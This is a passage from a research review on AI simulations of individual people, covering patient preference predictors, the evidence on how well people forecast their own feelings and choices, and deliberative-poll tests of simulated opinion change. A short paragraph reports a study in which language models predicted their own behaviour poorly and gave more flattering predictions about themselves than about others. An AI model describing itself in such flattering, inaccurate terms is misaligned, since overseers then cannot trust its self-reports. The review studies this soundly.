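According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, the idea of predicting patients' wishes from population data dates from 2007, and Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed it in 2014. Their patient preference predictor would use large surveys to work out what people with similar characteristics, such as age, sex and religion, tend to want. Critics objected that this treats patients as members of a group. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a version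 that fine-tunes a language model on material from the individual patient, such as emails, health records and questionnaires.

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox argued that this personalised version could fall back on the most common view in its training data when the patient held the opposite one. In their 2026 article, Earp and colleagues reply that this is a technical problem, since developers can choose how strongly fine-tuning changes a model. However, Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned twins did worse on new studies than their best prompted ones, so the problem may be hard to solve.

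Other critics want certainty that the prediction matches the patient's wishes, or doubt that people know what they would want in a state they have never been in. Earp and colleagues answer that relatives couldn't provide that certainty either, and that the doubt applies equally to instructions patients write in advance. They think the tool should be compared with current practice, and they want doctors to use it while still consulting relatives.

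*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if there is good evidence of what a patient wanted, doctors can use it directly, and if there isn't, the model has nothing personal to learn from. This argument is strongest when there is either clear evidence or almost none. But a patient may have left thousands of messages that bear on the decision only indirectly, and we would need tests to learn whether a model can extract anything useful from them.

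Earp and colleagues are optimistic partly because of Park and colleagues' Stanford simulations, which they say predict attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy. That figure is relative to how closely people matched their own earlier answers when asked again. Earp and colleagues think it reasonable to assume, pending research, that this ability will carry over to medicine. In Park and colleagues' study it did not carry over to games with real money, so medical choices need to be tested separately.

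The closest test so far is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), a project that included Starke and Jox. The team trained several statistical models on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in SHARE. Earp and colleagues report an average accuracy of up to 70.6%, which the developers describe as equal to or better than typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. The figures for the models and for relatives come from different questions and different people, so a difference of two or three points means little. The models also learned from many people's survey answers, so the result doesn't show what one patient's emails would add.

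Tests of language models on treatment choices have used artificial patients. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 predicted the choices of 50 synthetic patients generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* reports that GPT-4 is about 70% accurate in such work at predicting average choices, but leaves open how well it predicts differences between individuals. That paper's synthetic patients came from a statistical model of kidney transplant decisions. Success would show that GPT-4 can recover the pattern built into that model, but real patients' choices may be less regular.

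Earp and colleagues had not finished and tested their own detailed prototype by April 2026. They propose testing predictors against healthy people's stated wishes, the same test used for relatives. Where possible, they would also include patients who are close to losing the ability to decide, and compare predictions made from earlier data with what those patients say shortly before losing it and, if they recover, afterwards. This would show whether the wishes people state in good health change as the hypothetical illness becomes real. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, so a predictor that perfectly matched healthy people's answers would still be wrong about many patients.

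Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style, two of the critics, suggested having the model draft a person's advance instructions while the person can still read and correct them, which would avoid much of the problem. Doctors would then rely on a document the patient had approved, and each correction would give the developers a real answer to score the model against. The patient would still have to judge, while healthy, what they would want in a state they had never experienced.

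## How well people predict their own choices

When people write advance instructions for medical care, they are making predictions about themselves. Many of the answers that researchers use to build and score digital twins are also predictions of this kind, so how meaningful a twin's score is depends partly on how well people know what they will feel, want or do.

### Future feelings and tastes

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own future feelings an affective forecast. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert found that people usually know whether an event will feel good or bad but overestimate how strongly, and for how long, it will affect them. In a study that Gilbert, Wilson and others published in 1998, junior academics predicted that failing to get tenure (a permanent post) would leave them less happy for several years. Academics who had recently failed to get it were about as happy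 as those who had succeeded. These were different people from the ones who made the predictions, so the study didn't check anyone's forecast against how that person later felt.

Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that some of the error comes from how researchers word their questions. Someone predicting how an election will make her feel thinks about the election, but researchers often checked the prediction by asking how happy she was in general. When Levine's team asked how people felt about the event both times, they predicted the strength of their feelings much more accurately. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the error also appears in studies without this flaw.

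Projection bias is a related error, in which people assume that their future tastes will be closer to their present ones than they turn out to be. The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin gave it a formula in 2003. Let *u*(*c*, *s*) be how much a person enjoys *c* in state *s*, such as being hungry. If she is in state *s* now and will be in state *s*′ when she gets *c*, her forecast is

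predicted enjoyment = (1 − *α*) · *u*(*c*, *s*′) + *α* · *u*(*c*, *s*)

With an *α* of 0 she predicts correctly, and with an *α* of 1 she expects to feel exactly as she does now. Suppose a pizza is worth 10 to her when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, and *α* is 0.4. If she orders while hungry but will be full when she eats it, she expects a value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 but will get only 2. The error also appears in real purchases. Michael Conlin, O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang found in 2007 that customers were more likely to return cold-weather clothing if they had ordered it on a colder day.

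People are also in a particular state of mind when they are interviewed. If a woman describes her plans in the week after a redundancy notice, her AI twin is based on her views from that week, with nothing to show which of them are temporary.

### How much people expect to change

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked more than 19,000 adults how much they had changed in the past ten years or would change in the next ten. They recruited most of them through the website of a French television programme, and about 80% were women. In the personality study, 7,519 people took a short test describing themselves as they were now, then took it again either as they would have answered ten years earlier or as they expected to answer ten years later. The team compared people's forecasts with the memories of people ten years older, so the forecasts of 30-year-olds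 and the memories of 40-year-olds covered the same decade of life.

At every age, people forecast less change than older people remembered. The same happened with values, such as the importance of success or security, and with preferences, such as a favourite kind of music. In a last study, 170 people said how much they would pay for a concert. One group would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while the other would pay $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago in the coming week. These answers were hypothetical, as nobody bought a ticket.

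Quoidbach and colleagues had not followed people up to see how much they changed, as the psychology writer Jarrett (2013) pointed out soon afterwards. The older people might have exaggerated their past changes, for example. The team had tried to rule this out with data from MIDUS, a long-running survey of American adults, in which 3,808 people took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The similarity between the two results was 0.52, on an index where 1 means identical scores. In the French sample, the similarity was 0.51 between current and remembered personality, and 0.65 between current and predicted personality. People therefore seemed to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little, although the comparison is between different tests in different countries.

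Noise in ratings can also make people seem to underestimate how much they will change. Suppose a man's satisfaction with life stays at 8 out of 10 for a decade, but each time he rates it he has a one-in-four chance of answering 7 and a one-in-four chance of answering 9. Two of his ratings will differ by 0.75 on average. If he correctly predicts that he will stay the same, he will seem, on average, to have underestimated his change by that amount.

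MIDUS also allows a better test, because its participants forecast their life satisfaction ten years ahead and were interviewed again nine years later. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction*, compared the forecasts and outcomes of 2,390 people. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating was 7.98 at the time of the forecast and 7.94 nine years later, while the average forecast was 8.20. Younger and middle-aged people had expected too much improvement and older people too much decline, so Harris and Busseri concluded that most people don't underestimate how much their life satisfaction will change.

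Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same survey. They argued that a group's average rating can stay almost constant while each person's rating changes. Ignoring direction, people's ratings changed more than they had predicted. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, replied that direction also matters. They confirmed that the average change was 0.97 points and the average predicted change 0.82, but found that only 36% of people had predicted too little change, while 26% had predicted too much and 38% the right amount. These percentages also ignore direction, so the 38% includes anyone who predicted a one-point rise but had a one-point fall.

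Both sides are right about what they measured, but the gap of 0.15 points is small, and noise like that in the example above could produce it.

Harris and Busseri report that people's forecasts of their life satisfaction correlated 0.36 with their later life satisfaction. Their ratings of their current lives, given in the same interview, correlated 0.52 with it, and ratings from nine years before that interview correlated 0.45. A prediction that everyone's satisfaction would stay the same would therefore have ranked people more accurately than their own forecasts did.

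The forecast also adds almost nothing to a prediction of later satisfaction based on the current rating. The current rating alone explains 27.0% of the variation in later satisfaction, and the two together explain 27.4%. They correlate 0.60 with each other, so the best linear prediction gives the current rating a standardized weight of 0.475 and the forecast a weight of 0.075. Age seems to be part of the reason the forecast adds so little. Younger people made higher forecasts than older people, but older people turned out slightly more satisfied.

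Over shorter periods, people also expect to get better. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, followed 155 American students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. Participants rated their personality and values, predicted how they would rate them later, and then rated them again. The second group also took a quiz and predicted their future scores. On average, participants changed more and improved less than they had predicted.

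In the first group, the 78 people whose personality scores fell had predicted a gain of 3.6 points on a 100-point scale but lost 12.3. The 77 whose scores rose had predicted a gain of 7.7 and gained 13.1. Molouki and colleagues stress that the people who declined made much larger errors, but this is almost bound to happen when everyone is optimistic. If all 155 had predicted the average gain of 5.7, those who declined would have been wrong by 17.9 points and those who improved by 7.4. The actual errors were smaller, at 15.9 and 5.3, so the forecasts gave a little information about whose scores would rise or fall.

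Noise probably contributed here as well. People underestimated the amount of change on every measure except a ten-question personality test. That test was more reliable than the five-question version, with a two-week retest correlation of 0.92 against 0.80, so noise could cause less apparent change in its scores.

People have only a little insight into how they have changed. In *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences*, Driebe, Stern and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people what they wanted in a partner, then asked them again 13 years later. The two sets of answers correlated 0.42 on average. People's sense of how their ideals had changed correlated only 0.20 with the actual changes, even though they were judging past changes rather than predicting future ones.

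People also underestimate how much personality changes in general. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans to rate how much 25 characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. Participants rated the Big Five personality traits as changing less than nearly everything else. In panels covering 166,971 people in four countries, average personality changed as much as life satisfaction, health, income and self-esteem did, and often more. Language models learn from what people write, so they may have absorbed the belief that personality is fixed, although the study did not test models.

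### What people say they would pay or do

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real. Economists have measured it mostly by comparing what people say they would pay with what they do pay. John List and Craig Gallet reviewed these comparisons in 2001 and found that people overstated their willingness to pay by a factor of about three on average. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues found a median factor of 1.35 across 28 studies, with a few very large ratios pulling the average higher. For consumer goods alone, Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt estimated in 2020 that people overstate what they would pay by about 21%.

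If everyone exaggerated by 21%, a researcher could divide all the answers by 1.21, and a twin that learned the stated sums would still rank people correctly. But if some people exaggerate and others don't, the ranking is wrong too, and no single correction can fix it.

There is a similar gap between what people intend and what they do. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had tried to strengthen people's intentions, for example to exercise more, and had then measured behaviour. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36, about half as much.

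### Moral choices

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) gave students a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Each student stood in front of two cages connected to an electric shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that after 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine did not actually deliver any shocks.

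Of the 192 students who faced the real cages, 16% left the button alone. Another 83 students only read a description of the situation, and 34% said they would leave the button alone. The two groups were made up of different students, so the comparison doesn't show how many people would have acted against their own prediction. Some students also suspected a trick. On average they were 55% sure that no shock would follow, although most still felt very uncomfortable.

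Before the experiment, the students had judged ten hypothetical dilemmas in which they could harm one person to save several. Bostyn and colleagues used an odds ratio, which is 1 when there is no relationship, to measure how well these judgements predicted the choice about the mice. The odds ratio was 2.14 for the hypothetical choice and 1.35 for the real one, and the 1.35 was not distinguishable from 1. The students' scores for empathy, psychopathy and similar traits did not predict the real choice either. However, students who favoured saving the larger number reported less doubt and discomfort when they made the choice.

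Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, objected that the study was not the first such comparison, as they had published several. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice*, defended the null result by calculating that the real-life study had at least a 97% chance of detecting a relationship as strong as the one in the hypothetical version.

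The published figures support a weaker claim. They imply that the real odds ratio could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14, and chance could easily explain the difference between 1.35 and 2.14. The hypothetical judgements may have predicted behaviour weakly or not at all. The difference between 16% and 34% is stronger evidence that imagined and real choices differ.

Bostyn and colleagues also describe a 2012 study by FeldmanHall and others, in which people were more willing to harm someone for money in a real situation than in a hypothetical version of it. People in both experiments were more willing to cause harm than hypothetical answers suggested, but in the mouse experiment this spared four animals a shock, while in the money experiment it benefited only the person choosing. A twin that simply made everyone more selfish would match the results of the money experiment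 but not those of the mouse experiment.

People also overrate their own generosity. In *Feeling "holier than thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) tested whether people who claim to be kinder than average are wrong about themselves or about others. In one study, students predicted how much of a $5 payment they and their peers would give to charity. On average, they predicted $2.44 for themselves and $1.83 for their peers, while students who actually had the money gave $1.53.

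In another study, 90% of students eligible to vote in a coming presidential election said they would. Each also gave another student relevant facts about themselves, such as how interested they were in the election. The other students predicted that 67% would vote, and 61% did, according to an article in The Psychologist.

The averages don't establish that the peers were right about more individuals than the students themselves were. The peers predicted that 67% would vote and 61% did, so they could have been right about anywhere from 28% to 94% of people, depending on which people they expected to vote. The students' own predictions could have been right for between 51% and 71%. In a later paper, published in 2006, Epley and Dunning found that people's predictions about themselves were more biased than their predictions about others, but correlated more strongly with what each person did.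 Self-knowledge therefore helped people predict who would act, but made their estimates of how many would act less accurate.

According to the forum post *Others' predictions of your performance*, the bias probably arises because people rely on their goals and plans and give too little weight to their past results, a mistake that an outsider who has only the record can't make.

### Experiences that people cannot judge in advance

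The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* that for certain choices no amount of thought is enough. Her main example is having a first child. According to Paul, a woman can learn what parenthood would be like for her only by becoming a parent, which may also change what she cares about. Paul concludes that the woman can't assign a value to the outcome, so she can't rationally choose parenthood based on what she expects it to be like.

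A woman deciding whether to have a child can hear from other parents that they are glad they did. Paul doubts that this solves the problem, because their reports don't reveal what it would be like for her. Paul also thinks that if she simply followed the statistics, she would be setting aside her own point of view in one of the most personal decisions of her life. Paul suggests that she could choose instead based on whether she wants to discover who she would become.

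In reply, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats the value of parenthood as another thing the woman is uncertain about. For example, evidence from people like her might give a 70% chance that she would value being a parent at 8 and a 30% chance that she would value it at 2. The expected value is then 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2, which she can compare with the value of her present life without having to imagine parenthood. This answers the claim that she can't assign a value. She still has to decide whether to use the values she has now or those she would have as a parent, a question Pettigrew later wrote a book about.

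Experiments support one part of the reply, that other people's reports can be better evidence than imagination. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009) asked 25 women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to *Time*, some saw the man's photograph and a profile with details such as his home town and favourite film. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with the same man.

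The women who had only the other woman's rating made more accurate predictions. The same happened in a second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about being judged by their peers. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports that accuracy improved by 30% to 60%. The participants believed that information about the event would help them more.

Both samples were small, and a speed date doesn't change what people care about. The reports also came from students at the same stage of life, whereas a woman deciding about parenthood would need reports from people who were like her before they had children.

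### Whether a simulation can beat the person's own forecast

A twin built only from self-reports is likely to repeat the errors in them. The arithmetic shows when this becomes a limit. In 2002, Sheeran combined 422 studies and found that people's intentions correlated 0.53 on average with their later behaviour. Suppose a twin's predictions correlate *a* with what people say they will do, and what people say correlates *b* with what they do. If everything the twin gets right about behaviour comes through people's statements, its predictions correlate *ab* with behaviour. If it also uses other information, the highest correlation that is mathematically possible is

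*ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

| Twin's correlation with people's statements | Correlation with behaviour, through statements only | Highest possible correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

A twin that reproduces people's statements perfectly can't predict their behaviour any better than the statements do. A twin can do better only if it departs from the statements in the direction of what people actually do. The last column shows how large a gain is possible in principle, but twins may not be able to achieve it. When Park and colleagues added interviews and surveys to demographic facts, their predictions of choices in paid games did not improve, so their twins achieved none of that gain.

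To correct people's predictions about themselves in the right direction, a simulation needs evidence about behaviour. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) cites work by Lu and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on people's observed behaviour improved its predictions of what they did later. Even a crude correction could help. In Epley and Dunning's election study, 90% of students said they would vote and 61% did, so at most 68% of those who said yes voted (61 / 90). A model given this figure from an earlier election could remove most of the students' optimism by lowering their predictions, while keeping the order of who was more likely to vote.

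The role of a person's own forecast depends on what the twin has to predict. If the target is her stated answer to a hypothetical question, that answer is the ground truth, even if she would act differently. Her answer may change when she is asked again, so the natural reference point is her test-retest agreement. A twin that comes close to that level has done all the task requires, which includes reproducing her hypothetical bias.

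If the goal is to predict what a person will actually do, a twin can be more accurate than her own forecast. Other people's forecasts are already more accurate than self-predictions when the task is to estimate how many people will act. Improving on self-predictions for each individual is harder, given Epley and Dunning's 2006 finding that people's predictions about themselves correlate more strongly with behaviour than other people's predictions do. A twin's accuracy is limited by how consistently the person would act if the same situation came up again. Researchers can measure that consistency in a repeated game, but hardly ever in a choice that people face once.

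A person's own forecast of how she will view a choice after living with it for years is a weak benchmark for a twin. In MIDUS, assuming no change was more accurate than people's own forecasts. How much better a twin could do depends on how much of her later view is determined by present facts and how much by future events, which nobody has measured. Paul's argument raises a problem that accurate prediction wouldn't solve. If parenthood changes what a woman values, a twin might correctly predict that she will be glad of her choice, but she would still have to decide how much the approval of a person with different values should count now.

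No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared a model's forecast of a person with that person's own forecast of the same outcome. The nearest equivalent is *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort, 2026), which asked language models to predict their own behaviour in nine tests, such as whether they would give in to pressure. When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated 0.24 with their behaviour. The correlation was 0.28 when they answered for "capable AI agents in general", so asking a model about itself did not improve the predictions. Like Epley and Dunning's students, the models also made more flattering predictions about themselves than about others.

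The same comparison would suit a study of people and their AI simulations. Researchers would ask each person what she will do and what someone like her would do, have her simulation predict what she will do, and score all three predictions against what she does.

Researchers could make a first attempt without waiting ten years, because MIDUS already contains people's forecasts from 2004–2006 and their ratings nine years later. They could build twins from the earlier answers alone and have the twins predict the later ratings, after checking that the model had not memorised the public data. The twins would need a correlation above 0.36 to beat people's own forecasts, and above 0.52 to beat the assumption that nobody changes.

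## What deliberation does to opinions, and whether models foresee it

A reflective conclusion is what a person would believe after more information, argument and time to think. Researchers have never measured one, because nobody can give a large group of people twenty years of study and then ask them again. They have, however, measured how opinions change when people spend an hour or a few days considering a question more carefully than usual. This is the closest available substitute, but it falls well short because people have little time, the organisers choose the arguments, and few researchers have checked whether the new opinions last. Still, researchers can test simulations against the measured changes.

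### A weekend of deliberation

A deliberative poll is meant to show what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. The organisers survey a random sample of people and then bring them together, usually for a long weekend. Everyone gets briefing material that an advisory committee, whose members hold opposing views, has checked for balance. Participants discuss the issue in randomly assigned small groups, with moderators who must not reveal their own views. Each group also agrees on questions for panels of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, participants answer the original questionnaire again in private, and they don't have to reach a consensus. A control group answers the questionnaire both times but doesn't attend, which shows how far opinions would have moved anyway.

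*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, a poll that brought 526 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019. All but three stayed to the end. The control group had 844 people. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Democrats and Republicans started far apart on 26 of them, with at least 15% of one party at one end of the scale and at least 15% of the other party at the opposite end. The table shows the average ratings for five of the 26.

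| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 | 2.39 | 7.05 | 4.72 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific trade agreement | 7.16 | 8.56 | 4.24 | 6.15 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 | 6.34 | 3.26 | 2.57 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.82 | 3.51 | 2.68 | 1.35 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.94 | 3.5 | 2.96 |

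The parties' averages moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, and on 20 the change was clearly larger than in the control group, whose opinions hardly moved. On all 26 proposals, the most extreme participants also moved more than equally extreme people in the control group. That comparison is needed because people who start at 0 or 10 can only move inwards, so noise alone would make such people in both groups look more moderate the second time.

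After deliberation, both parties were more favourable to the trade agreement, and Democrats ended further from the centre than either party had started. Both parties turned against the savings bonds, and Democrats expressed concern about the cost of such plans given the national debt. A forecaster who knew only the starting opinions and assumed that people compromise could not have predicted these two results. The forecaster would have needed to know which arguments would persuade the participants.

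The format of a discussion also affects how opinions change. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has described how discussion can make people more extreme when the group hears mostly one side. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the opposite result in Dallas to balanced material, neutral moderators and private answers. They note that in earlier polls that tested the parts of the format separately, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

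### Ten months later

Most of the change in opinion faded. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again in July 2020. Their paper, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), combines each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table gives the participants' average scores.

| Subject | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
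|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

The participants' scores still differed slightly from their starting point, but the difference seems to disappear after accounting for the control group's changes. This fits the evidence from repeated surveys that most changes of opinion are temporary.

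On immigration, someone who predicted in 2019 that opinions would not change would have missed the July 2020 average by 0.33, compared with 0.84 for someone who expected the result of the deliberation weekend to last.

Voting was different, with participants favouring Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points in October 2020, compared with 3.8 in the control group. Part of this gap probably existed from the start, because the participants were slightly more liberal and better educated than the control group. To account for this, Fishkin and colleagues used the control group to predict how people with given views and backgrounds in 2019 would vote. Participants near the middle of the scale were more likely to choose Biden than predicted. The researchers suggest that the weekend made people more engaged in politics, and participants did follow the campaign more closely.

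Fishkin and colleagues argue that fading opinion changes don't undermine a deliberative poll, which is meant to record what people think while the arguments are fresh. The fading is a bigger problem for anyone using the poll to estimate what people would conclude on reflection. The answer at the end of the weekend is the better target for a simulation if participants later forgot good reasons, but the answer ten months later is better if the weekend swayed them in a way they would not endorse on further thought.

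### Thinking about moral questions

The evidence that a few minutes of reflection changes moral opinions is weak. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene had people read about an adult brother and sister who have consensual sex, then read either a strong or a weak argument that this is acceptable. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only when they had extra time to think. The sample was 142 people, according to Sykora's Czech student paper, *Reflektovani a usuzovani v moralnim rozhodovani*.

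*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) covers two larger, preregistered attempts to repeat the result with Czech students. In the first, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor two minutes of thinking time made a difference. In the second, with 717, the strong argument had a very small advantage, which did not depend on having time to think.

It is also unclear which way reflection moves people. In another experiment, Paxton and colleagues found that people who reflected more on a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers gave more utilitarian judgements, which favour the greatest total benefit. But Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports on a study in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral rules but not to consequences.

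A longer exercise did change behaviour. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) split the discussion groups of four large philosophy classes in California (1,332 students) into two sets. For one week, one set studied the ethics of eating meat and the other studied the ethics of giving to charity. Each student was assigned one article, could watch a video, and took part in a 50-minute discussion.

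In an anonymous questionnaire about a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The team also obtained receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

The three philosophers knew the material, the students and the study's design, but they had predicted different average results. Cokelet and Singer expected students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference, because philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong but report eating about as much of it.

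The result has some weaknesses. The team had planned to measure behaviour with free meal vouchers, but only a third of the students used them, and the same share of each group, 10%, chose a meal without meat or fish. The receipts became available later, so the team could not register its analysis of them in advance. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* reports no sign that meat purchases rose again during the two months of monitoring, but that is a short time to test whether a moral conviction lasts.

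The students' conclusions also seem to have depended on who taught them. All nine instructors of the meat groups were vegetarians, but 27% of one instructor's students agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 59% of another's. Each instructor had only about 60 students in the data, but differences this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. A simulation that predicts what a student would conclude after studying the question may therefore need to specify the teacher.

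People can also change their opinion without acting on it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues ran a follow-up with 730 students, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. According to a summary by the research group Faunalytics, 34% of students said afterwards that they would avoid factory-farmed meat, but 32% of these students' larger purchases still contained meat, compared with 47% for the other students. Those who said they would avoid it may already have been eating less meat.

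### The average shift and the people who move

Researchers can use a simulation of deliberation to predict how far the average opinion will move, or which people will change their minds and by how much. In the invented example below, eight people rate a proposal from 0 to 10 before and after a discussion, and a simulation given their first ratings predicts their second.

| Person | Before | After | Simulated after | Real change | Simulated change |
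|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 3 | 7 | 5 | +4 | +2 |
| Femi | 4 | 8 | 4 | +4 | 0 |
| Greta | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | +2 |
| Hugo | 5 | 5 | 7 | 0 | +2 |
| Ines | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 | +2 |
| Jon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kim | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Leo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 5 | 5 | +1 | +1 |

The simulation gets the average exactly right, but it predicts who will change their minds no better than chance. It predicts that half the people will change their minds, including one of the two who really do. The correlation between real and simulated changes is zero.

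Predicting that nobody will change gives a lower average error for individuals than the simulation does. That prediction is wrong by four points about two people and right about the other six, so its average error is 1.0, compared with 1.5 for the simulation. When more than half of the people keep their opinion, predicting no change for everyone gives a lower average error than predicting any other single amount. A simulation can do better only by identifying at least some of the people who change their opinion.

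The simulated second answers also correlate 0.60 with the real ones, but all of that correlation comes from the first answers. Repeating the first answers unchanged gives a correlation of 0.68. Researchers who give a model people's starting opinions therefore need to score the predicted changes as well as the final opinions.

### Predicting how people respond to comments

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared real and simulated changes of opinion person by person. They asked 391 people in the UK about a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. For each topic, participants rated their opinion on a five-point scale, read three comments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and rated it again. Six language models then simulated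 each participant, given the person's first opinion, demographic facts, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and the same comments.

Five of the six models showed no reliable bias, so they predicted the average final opinion about right. Their errors for individuals were much larger, averaging between 0.64 and 0.90 points. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest bias, 0.01 points, but the second-largest average error for individuals, 0.82 points. The simulation in the table also did well for the group but was often wrong about individuals.

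The models also changed their simulated opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. They predicted too many neutral answers and failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. Demographic facts and personality scores did not consistently improve their predictions. When the models also had to predict people's first opinions, they failed at both steps.

Pohl and colleagues' main comparison includes the six models but no forecast that nobody changes. That forecast's average error would equal the average size of people's changes. Pohl and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.87 for the size of these changes, which is consistent with more than one average. If 60% of people stayed put, 25% moved by one point, 10% by two and 5% by three, the standard deviation would be 0.86 and the forecast's average error 0.60, lower than that of any of the models. If 50%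 stayed put, 30% moved by one point, 15% by two and 5% by three, the standard deviation would be 0.89 and the average error 0.75, and four of the six models would do better. In both cases, the best model would be at most slightly more accurate than predicting no change.

### Simulated discussions

Reading three comments is a very brief form of deliberation, and the participants did not talk to one another. Researchers often simulate whole discussions, but they have mostly checked the simulations against something other than the people simulated. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reviews several that were checked against mathematical rules or social media trends. A common rule is the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people move towards the opinions of those around them but stay partly attached to their starting opinions. Agreement with such a rule is weak evidence, because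 the rule may not describe how people change. In the simplest form of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, where everyone is equally influential and equally attached to their starting opinion, the group's average opinion cannot change, but in Dallas it did.

The most thorough test of simulated discussions is *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), in which language models played Korean citizens with detailed fictional profiles. On eight policy questions, the share of simulated citizens choosing a given side differed from real survey results by 29 percentage points on average across demographic groups. The simulated citizens then debated for three rounds in groups of six, with three on each side of a question. Between 35% and 50% of them changed sides.

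Two controls showed that the discussion was not the main cause. In one, each simulated citizen saw only its own earlier contributions. In five of the six models, these rooms ended with nearly the same split of opinion as the real debates. In the other, the team asked the question again without any discussion, and 16% of their main model's answers changed, which is the kind of noise also seen when people are retested.

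The prompt's wording also affected how many simulated citizens changed sides. About half did when it didn't mention their starting position, but far fewer did when it restated that position in one line. A researcher could probably match almost any human rate of opinion change by adjusting this detail, so a match would not show that the simulated citizens change sides for the same reasons people do.

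Rooms on the same question tended to end in about the same place whether everyone started in favour, everyone started against, or the room was evenly split. That was the side most simulated citizens had chosen in the survey, and on five of seven questions it did not match the real public's opinion. Jang and colleagues cite similar earlier work in which simulated partisans drifted towards the model's own position. A long simulated debate may therefore reflect the model's prior more than where the debate would lead real people.

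The last part of the study used a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about two nuclear reactors. The team built 498 simulated participants from real respondents' answers to the first survey and ran the same debates with them. The simulated group's opinions did not match the real panel's at the start, and they did not change in the same way between surveys. The group also gave little weight to arguments that the prompt attributed to other participants. The poll's outcome had been public for years, so the recency of the event doesn't explain these failures. The study compared only overall opinions, so it doesn't show whether the models could predict which members would change their minds.

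### A test that is still missing

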